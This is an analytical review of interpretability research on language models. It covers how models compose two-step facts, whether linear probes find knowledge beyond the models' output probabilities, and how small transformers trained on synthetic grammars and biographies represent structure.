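Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to find where each step happens. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. When the question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the intermediate answer, Lennon, tended to become decodable in the early layers at "Imagine", the last token of the first step. The final answer, Yoko Ono, became decodable in later layers at the final token. Blocking attention between these two tokens often changed the output, mostly when the block covered middle layers.

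This suggests that the model may fail when it identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may lack the stored facts needed to find his wife. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through some of its layers.

| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | First layer, right answers | First layer, wrong answers | Wrong answers repaired |
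|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The first four columns of figures are for the bridge entity at the end of the first step, and the last is for back-patching at the same token. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions in four models but slightly earlier in the other two, so its late appearance can't fully explain the failures.

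The repair rates also need a control. A question counted as repaired if any combination of layers produced the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. With that many attempts, random changes would probably also correct some wrong answers. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, since only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

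### Right answers without the intermediate step

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. For example, it may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because an article in its training data mentioned both the song and her. Biran and colleagues therefore removed questions that a model still answered correctly when the prompt omitted the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is").

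These filters can miss subtler shortcuts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might correctly answer the United States simply because she is American. A stricter test from 2025 leaves out questions whose starting entity and answer may have appeared together in the training text. Researchers can only approximate this filtering for models whose training data is unpublished.

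Testing a model on invented facts ensures that it has not already read the combined fact. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on such facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two invented facts. They could, however, combine an invented fact, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, with a real one. The models can therefore do some two-step reasoning without shortcuts, but not with every pair of facts they have learned.

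### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a question one step at a time, the bridge entity should become decodable in an earlier layer than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions with two to four steps from the MQuAKE benchmark. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model answered the whole question and each step correctly. They compared the first layer where the final answer was decodable at the last token with the first layer where the first bridge entity was decodable at the starting entity.

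| Llama 3 8B | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average first layer, bridge entity | 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Average first layer, final answer | 10.1 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Questions where the answer came first | 37% | 46% | 70% |

The last row covers only questions for which both entities were decodable, between 116 and 258 for each length. The paper's statement that two-step questions show no inversion is true only of the averages, since the answer came first in more than a third of the individual questions.

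Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once in early layers, including facts needed for later steps, and that attention in deeper layers selects the answer. Chance is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Patchscopes often produces random text from early layers, and they note that this text may include common names such as countries and cities. If longer questions more often end in such names, their answers will seem to appear early. Two filters that removed the least relevant 90% of descriptions reduced the answer's lead on four-step questions from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one and 0.8 with the other.

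The study gives good reason to doubt that the steps follow a strict order through the layers, but it doesn't establish that an early answer guides the output. In GPT-J, the final answer appeared on average after the first bridge entity for every question length, yet this was the model where disrupting early layers at the last few tokens did more damage than disrupting them at the starting entity. In Llama, where the answer often came first, disrupting the last tokens had much less effect.

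### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch so that they knew exactly what it had seen. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The model learned all of these facts singly. It also trained on 273,600 two-step combinations, but 5% of the facts never appeared in any of them. The test used new combinations of both kinds of fact:

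| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also trained in combinations | Also trained in combinations | perfect | 100% |
| Trained only singly | Also trained in combinations | improved late in training | 97% |
| Also trained in combinations | Trained only singly | near chance | 97% |
| Trained only singly | Trained only singly | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a fact as the second step only if its training had included that fact in combination with others. The logit lens showed the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) clearly by layer 5, so the first step wasn't causing the failures. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bridge entity's hidden state with one from a different fact leading to the same entity. Late in training, the model often still gave the right answer, even when the replacement came from a fact that had appeared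 only on its own in training.

The model's difficulty with two-step questions arose in the upper layers. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-step question, the upper layers must look up the second fact, starting from a hidden state instead of an input token. They are never trained to do this for facts that the model learns only on their own. A linear map could reproduce the upper layers' computation almost perfectly for single facts but less well for two-step questions, which supports this account.

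The looped model passes its hidden states through the same four layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. It did much better on the combinations that the standard model had failed on. With natural-language facts from Wikidata, the looped GPT-style model scored 79% when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination during training, and 66% when neither fact had.

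These results fit the findings with invented facts. Before fine-tuning, a model may have used a well-known fact about a programming language in many contexts, but it has never used a newly invented fact as a second step. The results also give a more specific explanation than the intermediate answer appearing too late. The upper layers may be able to output an answer without being able to look it up.

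### Heads that carry the bridge entity

The second step also depends on the bridge entity reaching the position where the model produces its answer. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads that carry it there in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They asked the same questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, keeping only those for which the model knew both facts and couldn't answer the shortened versions. Even then, Llama answered only 35% of the English two-step questions correctly.

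To select heads, they estimated how important each was for three kinds of question and combined the standardised results:

score = first step alone + whole question − second step alone

They used the subtraction because a head that carries the bridge entity should matter less when the prompt already names it. They then replaced each candidate head's output with its average over other prompts and kept the heads whose replacement made the right answer less probable. This left 70 of Llama's 5,120 heads and 42 of Qwen's 5,120 as general heads, which ranked highly in all five languages. It also left separate sets for individual languages, which they checked with Patchscopes.

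Disabling all the general heads together reduced the log-probability of the right answer 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads in the same layers. For Korean questions in Llama, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 49% to 6%. Kim and colleagues also doubled the general heads' output on questions that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. This corrected 37 to 52% of the wrong answers in Llama and 12 to 35% in Qwen. Doubling the output of random heads corrected an average of 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

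The general heads are clearly important for two-step questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is weaker. The Patchscopes check did not cover them. The contrast between the three kinds of question also changed the ranking of heads little, since importance for whole questions alone had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the full score. Random heads are an easy comparison because the selection kept only heads whose removal did harm. A better comparison would be heads selected in the same way for their importance to single-step questions.

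The language-specific sets of heads did go through the check, but it was lenient. It used the whole layer's hidden state rather than the head's own contribution, and a head passed if the bridge entity appeared once anywhere in the generated text. These sets barely overlapped between languages, which Kim and colleagues take as evidence of separate circuits. However, they had first removed the heads shared by all five languages, and small random sets from 5,120 heads would also barely overlap.

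### When the bridge and the answer disagree

If a researcher can decode "John Lennon" but the model names the wrong spouse, the first step has probably worked, and the problem is more likely to be in passing that answer to the second step or looking up Lennon's wife. Results from back-patching and doubling the heads' output suggest that some of these failures can be repaired without teaching the model new facts. But if Patchscopes supplied "Lennon" while generating its description, the first step may have failed. Biran and colleagues could also decode the correct final answer at the last token for 33 to 65% of the questions that models got wrong.

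The opposite case, a right answer with no decodable bridge entity, is also common. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes failed to find the bridge entity at the end of the first step for 54% of correctly answered questions. The method may have missed it, the model may have used a shortcut, or the model may have gone directly from the starting entity to the answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) examines tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author, and finds that models solve some through the intermediate answer and others directly, with no readily detectable trace of it. Models tended to answer directly when a simple translation led from the input vector to the answer's output vector.

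Failing to decode the bridge entity is weak evidence that the model reasoned without it, because a trained probe might still find Lennon in a format that the logit lens and Patchscopes miss. Researchers could then replace the state found by the probe with one for another performer. If the answer changed to that performer's spouse, the model very likely used the bridge entity to reach its original answer.

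## Comparing the probe with the model's own answer

Researchers could sometimes decode the right answer to a two-step question from a model that gave a wrong one. Many papers claim more broadly that models contain knowledge that their answers don't show. To support that claim, a probe has to beat both chance and what anyone could learn from the model's output, including the probabilities of answers that the model didn't choose. Studies that make this comparison disagree widely about how much the probe adds.

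### From truth probes to error probes

The first truth probes classified statements that researchers had written. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations for true and false statements, Burns and colleagues found similar information without labels, and Marks and Tegmark reported a linear structure that separates true statements from false ones. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so Burns and colleagues could do without labels by looking for a direction in the activations that gives the two opposite scores.

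In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B tasks from several datasets, including trivia questions, and trained probes to predict which of the models' answers were wrong. The probes detected errors better at the exact answer than at the last token. For example, if a model writes, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city on the east coast," the exact answer is "Sydney". In some cases the activations pointed to the correct answer even though the model had written a wrong one.

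These error probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling different kinds of facts. This suggests that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a general one. Probes may also transfer well simply because the model's output probabilities reveal errors in the new dataset too. Orgad and colleagues therefore also reported transfer scores after subtracting a baseline based on the output scores.

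### Ranking the candidate answers

A probe that flags wrong answers may only detect that the model is unsure, which is much less than knowing the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a method ranks the possible answers to a question. Let S be any method that scores an answer using information from the model. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. Then

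K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

This measure is close to an AUC for a single question. Knowledge is external if the method S uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if S can also use the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method ranks the answers clearly better than every external method.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to judge them, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. The three external methods were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct. The internal method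 was a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and answer.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores for six candidates were:

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
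| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe orders every pair correctly, but all its scores are below 0.5, so it would reject even the right answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier. The tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" counts as a failure for the "True" method.

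The probe ranked answers better than any external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method, in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example). The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is more convincing because the probe's correct training examples were the models' first-choice answers. A probe that had only learned to recognise likely answers would have ranked these unlikely ones low.

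Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Picking a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have raised it to 44.3%, so the probe often failed to give a correct answer the highest score.

The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because it learned from labelled answers to other questions while the external methods had no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test, so the probe couldn't have memorised the facts it was tested on. But their main comparison doesn't include a text-only classifier or a probe on another model, either of which might also have learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

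### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied where information gets lost when a probe succeeds but the model's answers fail. They used 600 logical arguments, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. The model received the premises and a possible conclusion, and had to answer YES or NO. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a change between a positive and a negative statement.

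Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.96 and an accuracy of 90% on proof structures absent from the probe's training data.

Villuri and colleagues then looked at the logit margin, the score that the model gives to YES minus the score it gives to NO. With h for the final hidden state and u for the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix,

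m = u · h

When the model must choose between the two words, it answers YES if the margin m is above 0 and NO if it is below. The margin is a linear readout like a probe, except that its direction and cut-off come from the model. It requires no training and no access to the middle layers.

Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8, and three invalid ones have margins of 2.9, 2.4 and 2.0. The model answers YES to all six because every margin is positive. The valid conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine valid–invalid pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.7 makes five of the six answers correct.

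Much the same happened in the experiment. The margin's AUC was 0.89, but its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues chose a new cut-off on 29 of the 30 proof structures, tested it on the other, and repeated this for each structure. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the cut-off at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, though it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid.

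Adding four solved examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, but hardly changed the AUC (0.88 before, 0.89 after). So the examples mainly corrected the model's bias towards YES and did little to improve its judgement of the arguments. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, which no cut-off on the original margin could achieve.

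The larger Qwen3 models had no such bias:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice between YES and NO only | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with a new cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scores lower than the 4B model when it answers freely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. In the two larger models, the probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01.

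The wording of the prompt can bring the bias back. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, question wording, answer words and order of options. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved further from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUC varied much less. Testing a model's knowledge using only its yes-or-no answers may therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompt. The version of Qwen3-0.6B without instruction tuning also favoured YES, so training on human preferences did not create the bias.

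### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the probe and the margin together distinguish three cases:

| Case | Probe's AUC | Margin's AUC | What could recover the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off or examples in the prompt |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | reading the activations |
| Absent | low | low | neither |

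On the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. Only the remaining difference between 0.964 and 0.887 suggests concealment, and part of this may come from how the researchers made the false conclusions. When they removed the premises, making it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed, a probe still reached 0.82. Negating a true sentence often makes it sound implausible, and a probe can learn such cues because the same kinds of edit occur in every proof structure. When false conclusions kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, a probe reached only 0.59 without the premises, compared with 0.92 with them. The model did evaluate the arguments, but the trained probe probably also learned cues from the edits, which the untrained margin could not do.

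A second task removed these cues. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model must say whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone doesn't indicate the correct answer. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, which Villuri and colleagues classify as "absent". They also call this case "undetected", which is more accurate because a different probe might still find a signal.

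On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the margin's lead over chance was less than half the probe's. These results are the paper's best evidence of concealment, and they don't fit its general conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

Some failures fall outside the three cases. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of options. The margin ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, so it contained the information but linked it to the wrong letter. Reversing the margin's sign would fix this, but moving the cut-off would not.

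### When the answer's text is enough

One-word answers contain little text for a probe to exploit. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most studies of error probes work. In this setting, a classifier using ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, matched or outperformed the probes. For the 4B model, with labels from two language-model judges, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 and the probe 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so these errors were visible in the text.

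How researchers label answers can add to the problem. If they count an answer as correct when it shares enough keywords with the reference, the answer's wording partly determines its label. Any hidden state that reflects the wording will then also predict the label, even on new problems. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while strict judging accepted 5.5%.

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty but not in wording. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for a method that used output probabilities and features of the question. A classifier on word counts, given the same 48 tokens of text, was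 right 75% of the time, so the probe's score doesn't show that it found information missing from the output. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the final result appeared later in the right answer than in the wrong one in 78% of cases, so the probe may have detected when the model finished its working.

The activations may still contain further information about correctness, but an open-ended answer gives the probe so many visible cues that its score cannot show whether they do.

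### Predicting one model's success from another model

A probe that reads the activations before the model starts to write can't use the answer's text. It might still succeed by recognising hard questions, which it could do from any competent model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training probes on one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly. If a model's activations contain information about its own success that other models' activations lack, a probe on that model should predict its success better than a probe on any other.

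The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, along with a model built to represent texts as vectors, on three datasets of factual questions and two of maths problems. All the probes read the last token of the question. The table gives the AUC of the model's own probe minus that of the best rival, as a range over datasets.

| Model whose success the probes predict | Facts, all questions | Facts, models disagree | Maths, all questions | Maths, models disagree |
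|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Across all questions, only Gemma's own probe had an advantage. But Gemma's activations were usually also the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may just better represent how hard a question is.

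But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Llama could do well at predicting Gemma's success just by detecting whether Llama would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on those questions, because a new probe on Llama could have learned to detect whether Llama would succeed and predict the opposite for Gemma.

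On these questions, each model's own probe did better on all three factual datasets, but not on maths. The advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on what the particular model has memorised, while success in maths depends more on the problem itself.

The advantage is very small, however. The paper reports it as about 5% of the gap between the best rival's AUC and a perfect score, which is less than five points of AUC. The reported percentages imply that the models' own probes reached an AUC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 where the models disagreed on facts. These figures are averages over layers, so the best layer probably did better.

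The choice of questions also makes probes on other models less accurate. A probe that detects whether Llama can answer a question will tend to predict success for Gemma as well, but on these questions Gemma is wrong whenever Llama is right. Part of the gap could therefore come from these errors rather than from good predictions by the model's own probe. Even then, Llama's activations would contain information specific to Llama, so the result still supports the claim that models have some privileged information about their factual recall.

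### Recall is not the same as truth

Even a probe that detects something specific to the model may not be detecting truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of false answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may be relying on a strong association between the two, which they call an associated hallucination. They call an error unassociated when the model has no such association to draw on, as when it invents a name for the mayor of an obscure village.

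The hidden states for unassociated errors formed distinct clusters, which made these errors easy to detect. The hidden states for associated errors largely overlapped with those for correct answers, and standard detection methods failed on the associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned, true or false. A probe could therefore score well on a dataset full of invented names and still miss common misconceptions, which are more likely to convince a reader.

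This may also explain why truth probes do less well on realistic data. Many early test sets contained artificial statements, such as a city paired with the wrong country. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) used tables of facts to create false statements that were more plausible, and built other test sets from each model's own answers to questions. Their results for two open models partly confirmed the earlier findings, but probes still had difficulty generalising to text the models had generated. A model mostly generates text to which it assigns a high probability, so its own mistakes probably include many errors based on strong associations.

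*Not One Belief* trained a probe on a model's first answer, then applied it without retraining after the user replied. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output tracked the answer that the model kept. A probe trained to detect correct answers may therefore partly measure which answer the model is committed to.

### Two results from November 2026

Two studies from November 2026 probed models just before they answered factual questions and reached different results. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a probe on Qwen3-1.7B predicted which of 784 questions the model would answer correctly. It beat the best text-only baseline by at most three percentage points of accuracy, which was within the variation between test folds. On the public datasets PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe's lead was 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

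Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Refusals don't explain much of it either. Llama refuses far more often, and refusals count as failures to answer correctly, but without them its lead was still 20.8 and 17.7 points. Llama's probes also kept 81% of their advantage over guessing the most common label when applied to another dataset, while those for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B fell below that baseline on average. The paper suggests that Llama's training is responsible, because its developers taught it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

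The same study found that a probe could predict whether Qwen would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, beating baselines that used only the question's text by 7.4 points. This is weak evidence that the probe detects anything hidden from the output. The probe worked best in the last layer, and its direction corresponded most closely to variants of the word "as", because most refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probability that the model gives to that word might predict refusals just as well, but the baselines didn't test this.

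Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, report much higher scores. They collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five models about each one eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. A fact counts as known if at least 75% of the answers are right. For three of the models, they trained probes to separate known facts from facts that the model never got right:

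| Model | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.923 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.890 |

Question length gave an AUC of at most 0.58, and subject popularity at most 0.60. Aijaz and colleagues also report chance performance at layer 0, before the model has processed the text. This doesn't test how much the question's wording reveals, because they probed the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every question and so carries no information about the question at layer 0. A classifier trained on the question's words would test this, but the controls don't include one.

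The labels also make the task easier than in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, which labels a single answer that may be right by luck. Aijaz and colleagues leave out facts that a model gets right only some of the time. The models also differ. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that knowledge becomes harder to read linearly as models grow, but their best score comes from a model in the Llama family, which also stood out in the other study. The comparison within the Gemma family is better evidence for an effect of size, though it rests on only two models.

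### Why the gaps differ

The studies define the probe's contribution in different ways:

| Study | What the probe predicts | What it is compared with | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | which candidate answer is right | the best ranking from output probabilities | 14 to 57% in K, relative |
| Villuri and colleagues, logic task | whether a conclusion follows | the logit margin | 0.008 to 0.076 in AUC |
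| Ashuach and colleagues, facts | whether the model will be right | a probe on another model | −0.012 to 0.034 in AUC |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, public datasets | whether the model will be right | the question's text | 4 to 25 points of accuracy |
| Aijaz and colleagues | whether the model usually or never gets a fact right | question length or popularity | at least 0.29 in AUC |

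The baselines in the last two rows don't use the model's output, so those leads can't show that a model knows more than its output reveals. Part of the leads could also be explained by the same facts being hard for different models. Aijaz and colleagues found that one model not knowing a fact predicts that another doesn't know it either, with a precision of 76 to 99% across pairs from different model families. Much of that precision is due to most facts in their collection being unknown to every model, but the predictions still beat that base rate by 4 to 22 points.

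The results of Gekhman and colleagues and of Villuri and colleagues are harder to reconcile, since both use the model's output as the baseline. A badly placed cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. In the Volvo B58 example, Gemma gave particular wrong answers too much probability; the problem wasn't that it favoured "True" in general.

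The difference probably comes from the tasks. When the model chooses between YES and NO, the two possible answers are the same for every item, so one constant can correct a preference for either. When the question is open, the probability of writing an answer also depends on its length, its wording and how common the name is. Asking the model to verify each answer avoids some of these effects and was the best external method for every model. It came much closer to the probe in Llama than in Gemma, so the size of the gap also depends on how well a model can check an answer it would be unlikely to write.

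The studies also disagree about facts that models never state. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that models have no large store of facts they know but don't express, because the correct answer appeared in none of eight samples for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts. But Gekhman and colleagues found cases where a probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. A model may recognise an answer it fails to produce, and a probe that predicts failure doesn't test for this. Scoring the correct answers against plausible wrong ones, with both a probe and a verification prompt, would show whether the models lack the unknown facts or only fail to state them.

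## Models trained on data whose structure is known

A probe on an existing model can show that the model holds a fact, but not how the model learned it. The training data may have contained the exact question or only an article with the answer, and for most models outsiders can't check. Some researchers therefore train a small model from scratch on text they generate themselves. Because they wrote the grammar, facts or problems, they know the correct label for every probe and can keep chosen answers out of training. Zhang and colleagues used this design for two-step questions. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Meta and several co-authors applied it to grammar, facts and arithmetic in the series *Physics of Language Models*, which began in 2023.

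### Recovering a parse tree

Part 1 of the series, by Allen-Zhu and Li, uses context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a list of rules for replacing one symbol with two or three others. Starting from a root symbol, a program applies the rules level by level until only tokens remain. One of the grammars has the tokens 1, 2 and 3, and its rules include:

- 7 → 2 2 1
- 8 → 1 2
- 9 → 1 1
- 9 → 1 2 1
- 12 → 9 8

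The string 1 2 1 1 2 could be a 9 followed by an 8, or an 8, a 9 and the first token of a 7. Only the surrounding text determines which is correct. The grammars have seven levels and generate strings up to 729 tokens long.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained 12-layer versions of GPT-2 to predict the next token of such strings, without showing them the rules or the trees. They then trained a linear probe to name the symbol above each token at every level. The first token of a phrase can't reveal what the phrase will turn out to be, so the probe combines hidden states from the whole string:

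Gᵢ = Σᵣ Σₖ wᵣ(i, k) fᵣ(hₖ)

Here hₖ is the last-layer hidden state of token k, and each fᵣ is a linear function. The weights wᵣ(i, k) depend only on the two positions, not on the text, so the probe is still linear in the hidden states. On the hardest grammar, which has three symbols at each of the probed levels, its accuracy was:

| Model | Just above the tokens | Next level up | Next level up | Next level up | Just below the root |
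|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention uses relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2, attention fixed in advance | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| DeBERTa, an encoder | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The probe scores 25 to 51 points higher on the trained GPT-2 models than on the untrained one, so most of what it recovers comes from training. Near the root, it scores lower on DeBERTa than on the trained GPT-2 models. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this is because an encoder learns by filling in missing tokens, and the nearby text is usually enough to do that.

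In the GPT-2 models, the hidden states at and next to a phrase's last token were enough to identify the phrase. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing such strings. It fills in a table of which stretches of text can come from which symbols. To find that the string 1 2 1 1 2 can come from the symbol 12, it combines a symbol 9 that ends at the third token with a symbol 8 that ends at the fifth. A transformer that stored each result at the end of its phrase would need to attend from the fifth token to the third. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern in the trained models. After they subtracted the average attention for each distance, tokens at the end of a phrase attended most to the nearest ends of other phrases.

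The model with fixed attention always averages over the same windows of earlier tokens, so its attention can't pick out the ends of phrases, yet the probe did just as well on it. Its predictions were further from the true probabilities (a KL divergence of 0.00112, compared with 0.00043 for the model with relative positions). High probe scores are therefore not evidence for this attention pattern. A left-to-right parser would also have to keep track of candidate phrases that later turn out to be wrong, and the probes tested only for phrases in the correct tree.

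Theorists have since shown that transformers can do this kind of parsing. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a network whose neurons represent the entries of the table, and *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction for looped transformers. The second paper acknowledges that a network may be able to express an algorithm without learning it in training. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) notes that earlier work, including Part 1, did not address how models learn such algorithms or how much data they need.

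*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested whether models use structural information, in the simpler case of languages such as nested brackets. A linear probe found the current nesting depth in the hidden states, and removing the direction that encoded it almost completely destroyed the model's accuracy. However, depth is a single number, which is far less information than a parse tree contains.

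### When a fact becomes attached to a name

For *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They drew each attribute independently at random except the work city, which is where the employer is headquartered. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, with one sentence per attribute, always in the same order.

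After training a model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which come straight after the name in every biography.

To find out why, they trained linear probes on the last layer at six positions in each biography, just before each attribute. The probes could also slightly adjust the model's input vectors. The table shows how well a probe predicted the employer's first token at the earliest of these positions, where the model has seen the name but usually not the employer.

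| Biographies in training | Employer, earliest position | Questions answered, all attributes |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| Same sentences in five orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

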